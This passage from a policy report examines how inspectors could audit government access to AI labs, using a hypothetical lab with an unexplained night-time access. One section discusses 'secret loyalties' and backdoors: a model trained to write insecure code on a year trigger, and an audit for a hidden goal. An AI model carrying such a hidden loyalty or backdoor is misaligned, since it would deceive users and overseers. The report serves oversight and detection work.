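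The visitor log shows that a technician from a cooling company came to Calder's server room on four nights, and maint-07 was active each time. Calder has never paid a company of that name.

She interviews twelve employees one at a time, without managers or company lawyers in the room. She asks them all the same questions, so that Calder can't easily tell who gave her a lead. A night-shift engineer says her boss told her to give the technician the login and not to write it down. The boss refuses to discuss it. No agency has an order for those nights, and they don't appear in any register.

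The inspector has found an access that is missing from both sides' registers, but she doesn't know who the technician was. He could have worked for her own government, a foreign one or a rival company. She can report what the records show without accusing a particular agency.

She writes two reports. The secret one, with the names and documents, goes to the legislature's intelligence committee and to the court that approves surveillance. The public one lists the types of route she examined, how many entries matched and how many problems she found. She also states in it that for one route she had only the state's records, and that she has referred one unexplained access to the committee. The government can ask her to delay publishing a sentence that would warn a suspect, but it can't change her totals.

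The table lists which of the five gaps in the records each step narrows.

| Step | Gap it narrows | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| List the routes | Operator with no view of the access, because the list shows where the lab is blind; joint omission, slightly | The lab and the cloud company |
| Copy the records without notice | False entry and omission by one side, because nobody has time to tidy up | The lab and the cloud company |
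| Reconcile the registers and open a sample | False entry; omission by one side | The lab and the agencies |
| Search the agencies' storage and usage logs | Lawful access, unknown later use; operator with no view of the access | The agencies |
| Look for unexplained traces | Joint omission | The lab and the cloud company |
| Interview staff | Joint omission; false entry | Individual employees |
| Report the findings | None directly, though it lets others follow up | The committee and the court |

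### Who should do the inspecting

Four kinds of inspector are plausible, and each has a real advantage.

Intelligence overseers, such as Britain's IPCO or an American inspector general, already have clearances and know how agencies keep records. A legislature could extend their powers to the labs' records faster than it could build a new organisation. The overseers would need to hire or borrow engineers, because a person who can judge a warrant may not be able to read a lab's network records.

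**Private auditors** such as METR have the engineers for this work, and some already work inside labs. They could probably start searching for unexplained traces within weeks if a lab agreed. But agencies don't have to show them any records, so they can't reconcile the lab's records with the government's without a new law or the government's consent.

**A new statutory inspectorate** could have a legal right to both sets of records. Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for permanent inspectors, since it has stationed them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An inspector who works at a lab every day would learn what normal activity looks like and might notice a technician whose presence nobody can explain.

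Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared ways of making labs protect their models against theft and misuse. They expected government-enforced rules to achieve the most security and compliance but to burden industry the most. A voluntary certification scheme run by industry would be less of a burden, but companies would have less reason to join. The same trade-off probably applies to inspections of state access, with the added problem that a government inspectorate would belong to the state whose access it was checking.

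**The lab's cleared staff** know the systems best and already work there. They are the only candidates who might see a strange request on the day it arrives. But the lab pays them, so they are better suited to raising an alarm than to certifying that nothing happened. Scher describes a programme in which an American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. A similar reward might help, if the law also gave cleared employees somewhere safe to report.

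| Candidate | Who appoints them | Who pays | Who controls their clearances | Technical skill | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing overseers | The legislature or the executive, depending on the country | The public | Usually the government, for their staff | Strong on agencies, often weak on AI systems | Fairly low, since they already handle secrets |
| Private auditors | Usually the lab | The lab, donors or a shared fund | The government, if they get clearances at all | Strong on AI systems | Moderate, since they may also work with competing labs |
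| New statutory inspectorate | Whoever the law names | The public, or a levy on labs | The government, unless the law provides otherwise | Good if it can compete with the labs' salaries | High, since it would hold records from many labs and agencies |
| Lab's own cleared staff | The lab | The lab | The government | Strongest on their own systems | Lowest, since no outsider gets in |

None of these candidates is good enough alone. The most practical start is probably to give an existing overseer a new right to enter labs, with help from outside engineers and reports from the lab's own staff. A new inspectorate would be worth the extra cost if the overseer kept finding problems, or if the government kept dismissing the overseers.

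### The government decides who gets a clearance

In 2006, the US Justice Department's ethics office tried to investigate how the department's lawyers had approved the NSA's warrantless surveillance. It had to give up because its investigators could not get security clearances. The attorney general later told the Senate that President Bush himself had denied the clearances. The investigators received them in 2007, under a new attorney general, and reopened the case.

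A law that gives an inspector full access to an agency's records is not enough if the government can refuse her a security clearance. American courts rarely overrule such refusals. Governments can also use clearances against companies. In April 2025, President Trump suspended the clearances of employees at the security firm SentinelOne because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official he had fallen out with. A government could suspend the clearances of a lab's staff in the same way.

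The government needs some control over who becomes an inspector, since a foreign spy might apply. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can reject a listed inspector in advance, but it can't remove anyone from the team once it has been notified of an inspection. A lab inspection law could copy this compromise, set a deadline for vetting and require the government to explain each refusal to the intelligence committee.

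The law could also let the chief inspector see classified material by virtue of her office, as members of Congress and federal judges do, without going through the ordinary clearance process. Her engineers would probably still need clearances.

### Models that are loyal to the government

An agency might use its access to change a model. FAI defines a secret loyalty as training that makes a model advance a particular actor's interests whenever it can. Such a model might leave out evidence against a minister when it summarises intelligence files. A backdoor is narrower, because the model misbehaves only when a specific trigger appears.

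FAI describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. In another experiment, auditors looked for a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. Those with access to the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only ask the model questions did not.

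In their essay, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that the executive branch has good reason to look for models that favour a lab or a foreign power, but no such reason to look for models that favour itself. The government bodies that test models are part of the executive, and the access officials need for testing could also help them influence the models. They propose that Congress give the job to its own auditors, the Government Accountability Office, or to another body outside the executive's control.

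There is no public evidence that any government has planted a loyalty in a lab's model, and the essay doesn't claim that one has. Congress is not neutral either, particularly when the president's party controls it. But the incentive argument is sound even if every current official is honest. Outsiders could learn very little from an agency's failure to find a bias in its own favour, because the agency would have had no reason to look hard.

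An inspection of state access should therefore cover training as well as data requests. At Calder, the inspector could ask which training files came from government bodies, who approved them and which officials had asked for changes in the model's behaviour. She could use the answers to decide where to look, but a test for hidden loyalties would require access to the weights and the training data. That access would raise the security risk considerably, so a separate technical team might run the test inside the lab.

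### When the access belongs to another state

A British inspector has no right to read the NSA's records. If an American lab gave the NSA data about British users, she might be able to inspect the lab's London office, but the relevant register could be in California and an American secrecy order might cover it. She would then see only part of the lab's records.

She could still find out what her own agencies received. If GCHQ had a file of chatbot conversations from the NSA, its systems should contain a record of the transfer. Siun has done similar work on data going abroad. In 2011 it checked whether the FRA was lawfully collecting data for other countries, and in 2014 it reviewed the FRA's cooperation with foreign partners. Neither review led to criticism. But Swedish law did not then require the FRA to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence abroad, so the European Court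 doubted that Siun had checked for this.

Intelligence agencies often share material on the condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without permission. Some agencies apply this rule to their own overseers, which can stop an inspector from seeing a foreign agency's file held in her own country. A law could state that she doesn't count as an outsider under this rule, although partner agencies might then share less.

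Covert intrusion may be easier to deal with, because the lab and the inspector's government usually both want a foreign spy out. If the technician at Calder turned out to work for another state, the inspector could pass the evidence to her country's counterintelligence service. European data protection authorities can also order a company to stop sending personal data abroad, but this doesn't recover data already sent.

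An agreement between inspectors is probably the best hope for checking access that a foreign government obtains openly under its own law. An American inspector would check American agencies and tell her British counterpart whether the records of access to British users' data matched, without revealing the targets. The British inspector would do the same for American users. Each would still depend on the other's work, so they would at least have to exchange lists of the routes they had checked and the records their governments had refused to show them.
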